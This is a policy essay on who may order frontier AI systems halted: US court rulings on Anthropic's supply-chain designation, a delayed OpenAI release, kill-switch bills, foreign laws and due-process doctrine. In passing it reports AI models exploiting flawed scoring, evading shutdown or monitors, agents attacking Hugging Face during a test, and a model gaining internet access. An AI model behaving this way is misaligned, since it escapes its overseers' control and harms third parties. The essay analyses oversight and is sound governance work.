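In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures and then, on 27 August, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She explained her reasoning in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

Lin found that the technical fear was mistaken. Once the Pentagon installs a Claude model, Anthropic cannot monitor its use, alter it or turn it off. New versions come only as replacements, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government produced nothing to rebut this. It dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model while it was running and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left distrust of the company as its only remaining argument.

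The government's case failed because of its reasons for distrusting Anthropic. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated this, together with the president's and Hegseth's posts, as direct evidence that officials were punishing speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The government's conduct also made its fear of Anthropic hard to believe. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the findings, Michael wrote in an email about the contract to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "we are very close here." By April officials were discussing how agencies could use the company's newest model.

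Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the measures took effect. She saw no urgency, since the Pentagon decides when to install each new model. At a hearing, Anthropic's engineers could have corrected the misunderstanding about remote control before anyone relied on it.

Section 3252 of the military procurement code covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description. The government admitted that it had no legal authority to ban contractors' other dealings with the company. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, so it does not have to buy Claude.

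### The appeals ruling in Washington

The government fared better with the parallel designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar argued that the Pentagon could simply decline to buy a model that did not suit it (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

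On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, noted that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. He accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had no remote kill switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever.

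Katsas also rejected the other objections. He reasoned that Hegseth did not have to examine every possible use of Claude to find a milder measure, and could choose a complete break with the company. He considered any failure to give advance notice harmless, because Anthropic received the supporting materials on 19 March and replied, and its request for reconsideration was denied on 3 June. On the speech objection, he found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

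Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded from the surrounding verbs, such as "sabotage", that "manipulate" requires deliberate and deceptive subversion. On her reading, the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

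Katsas has a point that an army relying on a model has to care what its supplier will put into the next version, however honest the supplier is. But every AI developer shapes its models by training them, so on the majority's reading they can all "manipulate" their products. Anthropic differed from the others in that it had said no. Such a broad definition lets the secretary decide which suppliers count as risks, much as "public order" did for French officials. Henderson's narrower reading at least gives a court something to test.

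The holding on notice is also weak. Hegseth had publicly called his decision final before he signed the findings, so the fact that he later declined to reverse it is poor evidence of what an earlier hearing might have achieved.

The two rulings are less contradictory than they look. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that, before the appeals ruling, the government argued that the designations were distinct actions under different statutes. The D.C. Circuit agreed and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under her narrower statute. The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin found retaliation and no urgency, while Katsas found no retaliation and no need for a hearing first. This may be partly because Lin was also judging the two posts of 27 February, which show the anger at Anthropic most plainly.

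Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when the wording Congress chose indicates a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, objects to the uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The government won, although the docket lists more than a dozen outside briefs for Anthropic and only one for the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

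On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, and the designation stays in force while it is pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to forecast from.

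### OpenAI delays GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the Fable order, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6, over cybersecurity concerns. Perez cites Guardian reports of a staggered release on 26 June and of the model's delayed launch on 9 July. He adds that OpenAI complied under protest.

The government had no power to require the delay. It relied on voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024 and that officials had extended to Microsoft, Google and xAI by May 2026. But OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its best models overnight, so the delay probably did not feel entirely voluntary.

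Still, this was the best-timed of the four interventions, because it came before the full release. It also suggests that the Fable order was more likely a response to a real, if badly explained, worry about hacking than another act of retaliation. Retaliation is a natural suspicion, since Hegseth had turned down Anthropic's request for reconsideration only nine days before the order. But a different department issued it, and the administration then slowed Anthropic's main competitor on similar grounds.

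### The cryptography request

On 3 December, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, wanted the companies to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

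According to unnamed sources in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling officials since the summer that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused.

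On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the results and were adding safeguards to their models, but they announced no pause. The White House circulated the statement along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who praised cooperation between the companies and the government. The companies and the government have now both acknowledged the danger publicly, but the request is still known only from press reports.

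The request may also become a binding limit. *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the agency is considering limits on such work. A binding limit would restrict research and publication openly, while an informal request has much the same effect without giving a judge an order to examine.

VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, which he considers smart and proactive. The NSA is probably better qualified than any other part of the government to judge a codebreaking model. But if he is right, there have been more restrictions than the four known episodes, and outsiders can't tell whether the others were sensible.

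### How the four episodes compare

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order | Supply-chain designation | GPT-5.6 delay | Cryptography request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Poor: export controls, no published provision | Mixed: two statutes, one win and one loss in court | None: voluntary agreements | None known |
| Stated evidence | Poor: one bypass, described orally | Poor: a four-page memo whose main claim the government dropped | Unknown: "cybersecurity concerns" | Fair: the companies' own findings, unpublished |
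| Imminence | Weak: model already public, bypass apparently minor | Disputed: Lin saw no urgency, the D.C. Circuit did | Good: full release was close | Fair: no immediate threat, but theft would be irreversible |
| Chance to respond | None before, weeks of talks after | None on the findings before, a written reply after | Good on paper: OpenAI could refuse | Good on paper: the companies could refuse |
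| Breadth | Poor: every user of two models lost access | Poor: all the company's products | Good: one model | Fair: one field of research |
| Review | No court ruling | Good: two federal courts | None | None |
| End condition | None stated; lifted after 18 days | None: permanent | None published; over by 9 July | None reported |

The designation has the worst evidence in the table and the best review, and the public knows how weak the case against Anthropic was because a court made the government file its records. If the government had been forced to make the same disclosure about GPT-5.6, the evidence might have turned out to be much better or much worse than it now appears. The ratings for the other three episodes therefore depend partly on what officials chose not to disclose, and classified evidence could improve them.

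None of the episodes began with a known condition for ending it. The Fable order still ended fairly quickly, probably because the bypass was a specific problem that the two sides could fix. Distrust of a company is much harder to fix, and nothing Anthropic could do would automatically end the designation.

### Whether any of this prevented harm

Nobody can show that any of the four restrictions averted an attack. When the Fable order arrived, Anthropic knew of no bypass that had led to harm. If weaker models could do everything described in the Amazon report, attackers lost almost nothing during the 18 days, and the share of the harm averted (*r* in the earlier formula) was close to zero. If officials were worried about a wider bypass that they have never disclosed, that share could have been larger. Defenders who had been using Mythos 5 also went without it for at least two weeks, and nobody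 has published an estimate of the flaws they would have found and repaired in that time.

The Pentagon's forecast got a rough test. After calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, the department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, so it kept using Claude when the company had the most reason to be angry. Its lawyers have not claimed that an audit for malicious changes found any. This is some evidence that the danger was small, but not proof, because the department mainly feared what Anthropic might put into later versions, which the department then declined to use.

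The public does not know what officials were looking for in GPT-5.6, whether they found it, or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result. A pause in cryptography gives banks, governments and software companies more time to move to the newer encryption, but its value depends mostly on whether they use that time and whether other developers find the same weaknesses. Two American companies found weaknesses independently, so a third developer may well find them too, perhaps one abroad that can ignore the NSA's requests.

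## Who can order an AI system to stop, and on what grounds?

In all four episodes, American officials either borrowed a power meant for something else or simply asked. No American law written for AI lets an official halt a running model because it is dangerous. Perez looked for such powers in forty documents whose main purpose is to govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding rule that lets a public authority order a halt, requires a company to carry one out, or requires a company to build in a way to stop the system. They are the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese regulations, a Vietnamese law and a California law on labelling AI-generated content.

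The count somewhat understates the legal powers to stop AI systems. Thirteen of the forty laws are state statutes on companion chatbots that largely overlap, and counting them as one would change the result to seven out of 28. Perez also leaves out laws about older activities that now involve AI, such as the Texas law that lets officials suspend a driverless vehicle's authorisation. Neither correction makes much difference for frontier models, though, because Article 93 of the AI Act is the only binding rule in the survey that applies to the general-purpose models underlying other systems.

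### How often anyone stops a harmful system

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit, collects reports of harm or near-harm involving AI. Perez took 1,400 incidents from it and asked what had stopped the system in each case or, if nothing had, what could have. Perez had two AI models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer separately under the same written rules. Perez then resolved their disagreements by a set procedure and dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

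In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system before the harm was complete. A private company's decision stopped the system in 76 of the other 241 incidents, a government agency's order in 58, and a court order in 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off the system in 34, and an automatic cut-off inside the system stopped it in 32.

Someone could have stopped the system in 340 of the 972 cases but did not. In most of the other 632, a technical means of stopping the system existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make others use it. Less often, nobody had built a means of stopping it.

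| Cases where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Informational harm, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic systems (also counted in the rows above) | 5 | 30 |

The number in the first row is large partly because Perez classified deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing authority, although reliable screening for them does not exist either. The two models agreed on what had actually stopped the system in about 80 per cent of cases, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 per cent. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and found that five needed correcting.

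The last row has limited relevance to frontier developers because only six of the 30 agentic systems that lacked a technical means of stopping were software agents. Fifteen were vehicles and eight were robots, and a car's failure to see a lorry in time is poor evidence about whether OpenAI could switch off its own agents.

The study also offers little evidence about preemptive restriction, because a catalogue of harms seldom includes dangers that someone quietly averted. The 80 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often early action fails. The study is better evidence of what happens once a system has started doing harm. Usually nobody stops it, and when somebody does, it is about as likely to be a company as a public authority.

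### What an order has to reach

An official with clear authority still has to decide what to switch off. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent: the model, the agent's connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different firms often control these places. If the developer stops the model, instructions that the agent has already sent may still take effect. If a cloud company shuts down the agent's program, someone can start it again elsewhere. Interrupting the agent at any of the six places does not recall payments or messages it has already sent.

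No law in the survey covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. Perez would let a public agency order cloud and hosting companies to interrupt specified activity when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. This power would have helped during the Hugging Face intrusion, when for several days nobody outside OpenAI knew which developer to send an order to. At present, victims depend on voluntary help. When the Conficker worm began spreading in 2008, security firms and internet registries formed a group to contain it, but a participant recalled that the group could not force its members to do anything because they would have left.

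Some researchers propose chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their authorisation. The developer would then have to justify keeping a system running, since it would stop by default. The scheme would also give whoever controls the renewals power over every user of those chips, including the government's critics.

### Powers already in force

Under Article 93, the European Commission can have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled before any harm or incident has occurred, if it can make a case that the measure is necessary and appropriate. It could therefore act in the hospital case, at least against a model on the European market. According to Perez, a provider that fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

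The AI Act treats systems in high-risk uses differently. Their providers must build in a "stop" button or something similar, which the people overseeing the system can use but public authorities may not. A business using such a system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. National authorities can order a recall, which may include disabling the system. They can also demand changes to a system that follows every rule but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Again, no harm has to occur first. The weak point is that the business using the system has to judge the risk largely from instructions that the provider wrote.

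Korea's *Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization* sets out the clearest grounds for an emergency order. The head of any central government agency may require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies install a shutdown function, so an agency might order a company to activate a function it never built. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole government would work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation of its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

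Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension or recall. Because this power normally applies only after an incident, it comes too late for the hospital case. The exception is for systems that were already running when the law took effect. During a transition period of 12 to 18 months, the authorities can ask for these to be suspended if they find a risk of serious harm.

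China's rules mainly concern content. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. Measures on human-like chatbots, in force since July 2026, also require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service. These rules don't require harm to have occurred, but the government usually orders a stop because a provider has disobeyed. Judicial oversight is most needed when regulators use such powers against unwelcome speech, which they can easily do.

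### What American lawmakers have proposed

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and any derivatives they controlled, but it would not have let officials order a shutdown. Developers would also have had to say in advance under what conditions they would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

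Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would give the federal government its own power to order an AI system to stop. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), sponsored by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the secretary of homeland security order anything from an account suspension to a full shutdown, but only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. The other kinds, which require no injury, include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its capabilities from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

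The bill therefore allows preemptive action against loss of control but not against misuse. In the hospital case, the secretary could not act on the test result, because the model has done only what its developer intended and the danger comes from criminals who might use it. The definition also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This makes sense for ordinary evaluations, where testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covered them. The sponsors could avoid this by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

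The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is the more preemptive of the two. A cabinet secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination, but the secretary would have to set out the facts in a written finding to keep the restriction in place.

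An order under this bill could apply only to certain users or purposes, or only while a particular safeguard was missing, so the secretary could require a filter on the hospital model without taking it off the market. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers, who would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary. Without such reports, the secretary may not know when to order a model stopped. California already requires developers to report some dangerous incidents within 24 hours, and New York will from January 2027, but neither state's law specifies what officials should do with the reports they receive.

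The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This clearly responds to improvised measures such as the June directive, but the clause applies only when officials cite that risk as their reason for acting. An official who cited a smaller or vaguer danger could still try to use export controls, and might face fewer checks than one who claimed that hundreds of people were about to die.

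Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked to Politico in October, would allow the government to block a model's release or use in limited cases. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, exceed the same figures of 50 people or $1 billion, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to issue the order, and *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports that no other agency or officer could suspend a model.

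| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence | Review | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Conditions the developer sets in advance | The developer | The developer's own safety protocol | No government order to review | Up to the developer |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of homeland security | The secretary's determination | The same secretary, then a federal appeals court | No end date |
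| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | A cabinet secretary | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | A hearing in the department, then a federal court | 45 days at most, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of similar size from three listed causes | A federal judge | A detailed case from the Commerce Department | The judge decides before any order | Not reported |

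Neither House bill is close to becoming law. The legislative tracking page *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026) showed no action by early September beyond referral to two committees. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune has drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar.

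Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed broader legislation than the company's draft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would let the government block risky training and require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

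### Is the bar too high?

Critics of Anthropic's draft have focused on its numbers. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports the complaint that it would let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. This is partly a misreading, because the figures of fifty people and $1 billion describe the harm a model threatens to do, so a judge could act before anyone died. The figures also resemble those in California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, and appear in the FRONTIER Act, so Anthropic did not invent them.

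Whether the figures are too high depends on what the order would do. In the earlier invented example, suspending a major model cost $20 million a day and averted half the expected harm. Against an attack that would do $1 billion of damage, a 14-day suspension would be worth its cost only if the attack were at least 56 per cent likely, and a 180-day suspension would never be worth it. So $1 billion is not an unreasonable minimum for switching off a widely used model. But suppose a filter cost $1 million a day and also averted half the harm. Using it for two weeks would be justified against a $100 million attack that was at least 28 per cent likely. The FRONTIER Act would not allow this, because it applies the $1 billion minimum to filters as well as full suspensions.

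The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle than the numbers. A judge who took it to mean that the attack was close would have to let a developer publish a dangerous model's weights if the first attack seemed months away. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes an earlier Anthropic framework that used the phrase "significant risk of catastrophic harm", which avoids the problem but gives officials more discretion. Legislators could instead keep "imminent" and define it to include the last realistic opportunity to prevent the harm.

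### Too slow for a regulator, or too easy?

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes the most detailed case that the company's draft would hamper the government. A judge would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or independent evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The judge already has to consider that harm to some extent, because an order requires finding an imminent risk to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. Still, listing only the harms of an order could lead a cautious judge to refuse one, and Anthropic would lose nothing by adding the harm of inaction if it wants a fair test.

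Hashim also argues that the draft would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He is probably right about state legislatures and courts, which the draft would prevent from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether the draft would weaken federal power, because the government has never said what law the June directive rested on. If the directive had no sound legal basis, the draft would give the federal government a real but narrow power that it may not have now.

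Courts can act quickly. In 2010 and 2011, American courts issued emergency orders against Waledac and Coreflood, two networks of hijacked computers. Perez points out that investigators first had to find the threat and work out how to interrupt it, which takes time no matter who signs the order. In an AI case, the Commerce Department would probably spend longer gathering enough proof to satisfy a sceptical judge than waiting for a hearing. The hospital regulator has only one disputed test and a week to decide, so it might well lose under Anthropic's draft.

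The FRONTIER Act would make it easier to stop an AI system, including for an official acting on a grudge. A provisional order could take effect before any hearing if the secretary decided in writing that the danger was too close to wait for one. Until a final order replaced it, courts could hear only constitutional challenges. The 18-day Fable order could have begun and ended under this procedure without any judge reviewing whether the evidence supported it. But the secretary would have had to identify the danger in writing, tell Congress within three days, and state the conditions for lifting the order. Officials are not known to have done any of these things in June.

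Anthropic's draft would probably lead to more missed threats, and the provisional orders to more wrongful restrictions. For a hosted model, a short wrongful suspension is usually easier to repair than a missed threat, which favours letting an official act first. That argument is much weaker when the developer is a critic of the government.

### Who gains from the rules

Hashim attributes the draft to a company trying to protect itself from a capricious government that has already targeted it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom he quotes, thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government unable to enforce rules against anyone. Both interpretations are plausible, and the fear has some basis. A federal judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech. A second department shut off the company's best models based on evidence the department never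 published. A company in that position may want a neutral judge for selfish reasons and still be right to ask for one.

Anthropic's proposed rules for evaluators are harder to defend. Developers would pay the evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act also allows for some audits, but under Anthropic's draft evaluators would certify themselves instead of obtaining a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. The government would often rely on an evaluator's warning, so weak evaluators could leave it with a power it never uses. Anthropic has promised to revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws, and Hashim reports that the company suggested future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

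People mean different things when they accuse AI companies of regulatory capture. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes critics who called an early version of the FRONTIER Act a giveaway to the industry because it would block state laws. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term "regulatory capture" for Amodei's November plan, which would add federal rules. That charge usually means that large companies welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford.

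In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin replies that the bill covers only the handful of companies building the most powerful models. This is a fair answer to the worry about small rivals, since start-ups outside the bill's scope would gain from the burden on their larger competitors, but it does not address the complaint about state laws. If Congress replaced those laws with a federal power that officials could rarely use, the largest companies would be less restricted than before.

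### Would voluntary pauses be enough?

Developers have halted or restricted some of their own work without being ordered to. Anthropic undid part of a model's training in February 2026 after finding that the model had learned to exploit flaws in how its work was scored, and froze some of its training environments in April. Perez notes that Anthropic disclosed neither step until the end of August. OpenAI restricted internal work on its Astra model in August, when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking, but development continued.

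On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a central system can now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.

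These pauses weaken the claim that any halt would ruin a frontier developer, since OpenAI lost 11 days and still released a new model in November. They also suggest that developers have the technical means to stop a model, at least when it runs on their own computers. The safety benefit is less certain. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The extra security work may be worth more than the lost time.

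A company that pauses voluntarily also decides what counts as a reason, how long to wait and whether to tell anyone. Anthropic's safety policy promises to delay development as needed in only two of the three competitive situations it describes. None of the main American developers' policies that Perez examined provides for halting a model that is already running. President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it recommends controls and audits but does not mention stopping a system.

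A good record of voluntary pauses is a reason for a regulator to request a pause before ordering one. A legal power is still needed, most of all when the developer does not believe there is a danger. Anthropic thought the Fable bypass was trivial, and the developer of the hospital model thinks the regulator's test was unrealistic. Neither would have paused voluntarily, whether or not its judgement was right.

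## What hearing and review should a restricted developer get?

A developer that thinks the government has misread a test will want to argue the point before switching anything off. In the United States, it can appeal to the constitutional guarantee of due process, which ordinarily requires officials to give notice and some kind of hearing before they take someone's property. Courts have accepted exceptions for more than a century, but those cases concern spoiled food, coal mines and bankers, so applying them to an AI model is an inference.

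### When officials may act first

On 2 October 1906 health inspectors went to a Chicago warehouse and demanded 47 barrels of poultry, which they said had gone bad. A city ordinance required them to destroy such food at once. The warehouse company replied that the poultry was sound and would keep for three months in cold storage, which left ample time for a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the city. It reasoned that somebody would have to guard the barrels during a hearing, and that lawmakers could decide whether bad food was an emergency. But the inspectors' finding did not bind the owner, who could sue afterwards. The inspectors would then have to pay for the food unless they proved to a jury that it was bad.

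The inspectors had also stopped all other business at the warehouse until the company gave up the barrels. The justices thought this "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", but did not have to rule on it because the company's lawyer had set the point aside. Shutting down a whole developer over one model's test result looks much the same. The lawyer also complained that destroying the poultry would destroy the proof that it was sound. An AI regulator can avoid that problem by ordering the developer to keep an exact copy of the suspended model, its safeguards and its logs. None of the seven binding AI rules that Perez found fully specifies what must be preserved.

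Federal law on surface mining requires the government to stop a mine at once if a violation puts the public in immediate danger. Congress was thinking of the Buffalo Creek flood of 1972, when a dam of mine waste collapsed in West Virginia and killed 124 people. Mine operators argued that inspectors were using subjective criteria, and pointed to three stop orders that had cost one company a good deal of money before officials overturned them. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). It treated the reversals as evidence that the appeals worked, but added that a pattern of abuse might be a different case.

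The mining law's definition of imminent danger would suit AI quite well. A danger is imminent if one can reasonably expect it to cause substantial physical harm before anyone can fix the problem. Imminence therefore depends on how long the fix takes. An attack two months away is imminent if hospitals need three months to fix their software, but not if they need a week.

The clearest general test comes from a banking case, *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may act before a hearing in limited cases that demand prompt action, if they have an important public interest and "substantial assurance" that the action is not baseless. In December 1986 a grand jury had indicted the president of a small Iowa bank for making false statements to the federal agency that insures deposits, and the agency suspended him the next month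 without a hearing. The indictment provided enough assurance because an independent body had already found probable cause. The Court also accepted that he might wait up to 90 days for a decision after asking for a hearing.

AI regulators have nothing like a grand jury. In the hospital case, the same agency would run the test, interpret it and sign the order. On the earlier figures, there is only a 15.5 per cent chance that a model is dangerous after one positive test, which is too low to give substantial assurance. The regulator's legal position would be much stronger if someone independent had checked the test before the order was signed.

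Ninety days is also a poor guide for short orders. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), officials had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court accepted that they could suspend him before a hearing, but it ruled for him because he might well have served the whole suspension before they had to prove their case. A 72-hour suspension of a model raises the same problem, since a hearing on the fourth day would come too late to shorten it.

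### Weighing a 72-hour suspension

To decide how much procedure someone is owed, American judges weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Justice Lewis Powell set out this test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without an oral hearing, although he had seen the reasons and could reply in writing. The Court thought this was enough, even though he might wait more than a year for a hearing, because doctors' reports usually settled such cases and he would get back pay if he won.

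Suppose a regulator wants to suspend the hospital model for 72 hours. At the earlier invented figure of $20 million a day, that would cost $60 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users. Unlike Eldridge, the developer gets nothing back if it wins, unless a statute provides for compensation. The risk of a mistake is high, because 98 of the 116 models flagged by the test in the earlier example were harmless. The government's interest in preventing a $100 billion attack weighs against hearing the company first only to the extent that doing so would reduce that protection.

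Suppose the company gets 24 hours to reply in writing, and these replies expose half of the false alarms without ever clearing a dangerous model. That would spare 49 harmless models a $60 million suspension each, saving $2.94 billion, or about $25 million for each of the 116 flagged models. But the delay also adds a day in which an attack could happen. It is worthwhile if the chance of an attack on that day is below one in 4,000, which is the $25 million saving divided by the $100 billion harm from an attack.

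After one positive test, the overall chance of an attack was 3.1 per cent. If that risk is spread evenly over a year, it is about one in 12,000 a day, and the regulator should hear the company before acting. If it all falls within a month, the daily risk rises to about one in 1,000, which justifies acting before a hearing. Even then, a two-hour phone call beforehand would be worthwhile if it exposed a quarter of the false alarms, because it would save about $13 million per flagged model and add about $9 million of risk. The right procedure therefore depends heavily on how soon an attack could come, which a capability test does not measure.

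Judges do not put numbers into Powell's balance. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the balance also leaves out the dignity of being heard, though dignity matters less for a company than for a disabled worker. AI tests are new and disputed by experts, unlike the routine medical reports Powell could rely on, so a chance to question the testers is probably worth more to a developer than an oral hearing would have been to Eldridge.

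### Should an official or a judge decide first?

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a federal inspector who finds workers in imminent danger must warn them and their employer and recommend that the labor secretary seek a federal court order. The inspector cannot close the site. A judge can issue the order without hearing the employer, but it then lasts at most five days. Surface mine operators do not have this protection, and neither did the Iowa banker.

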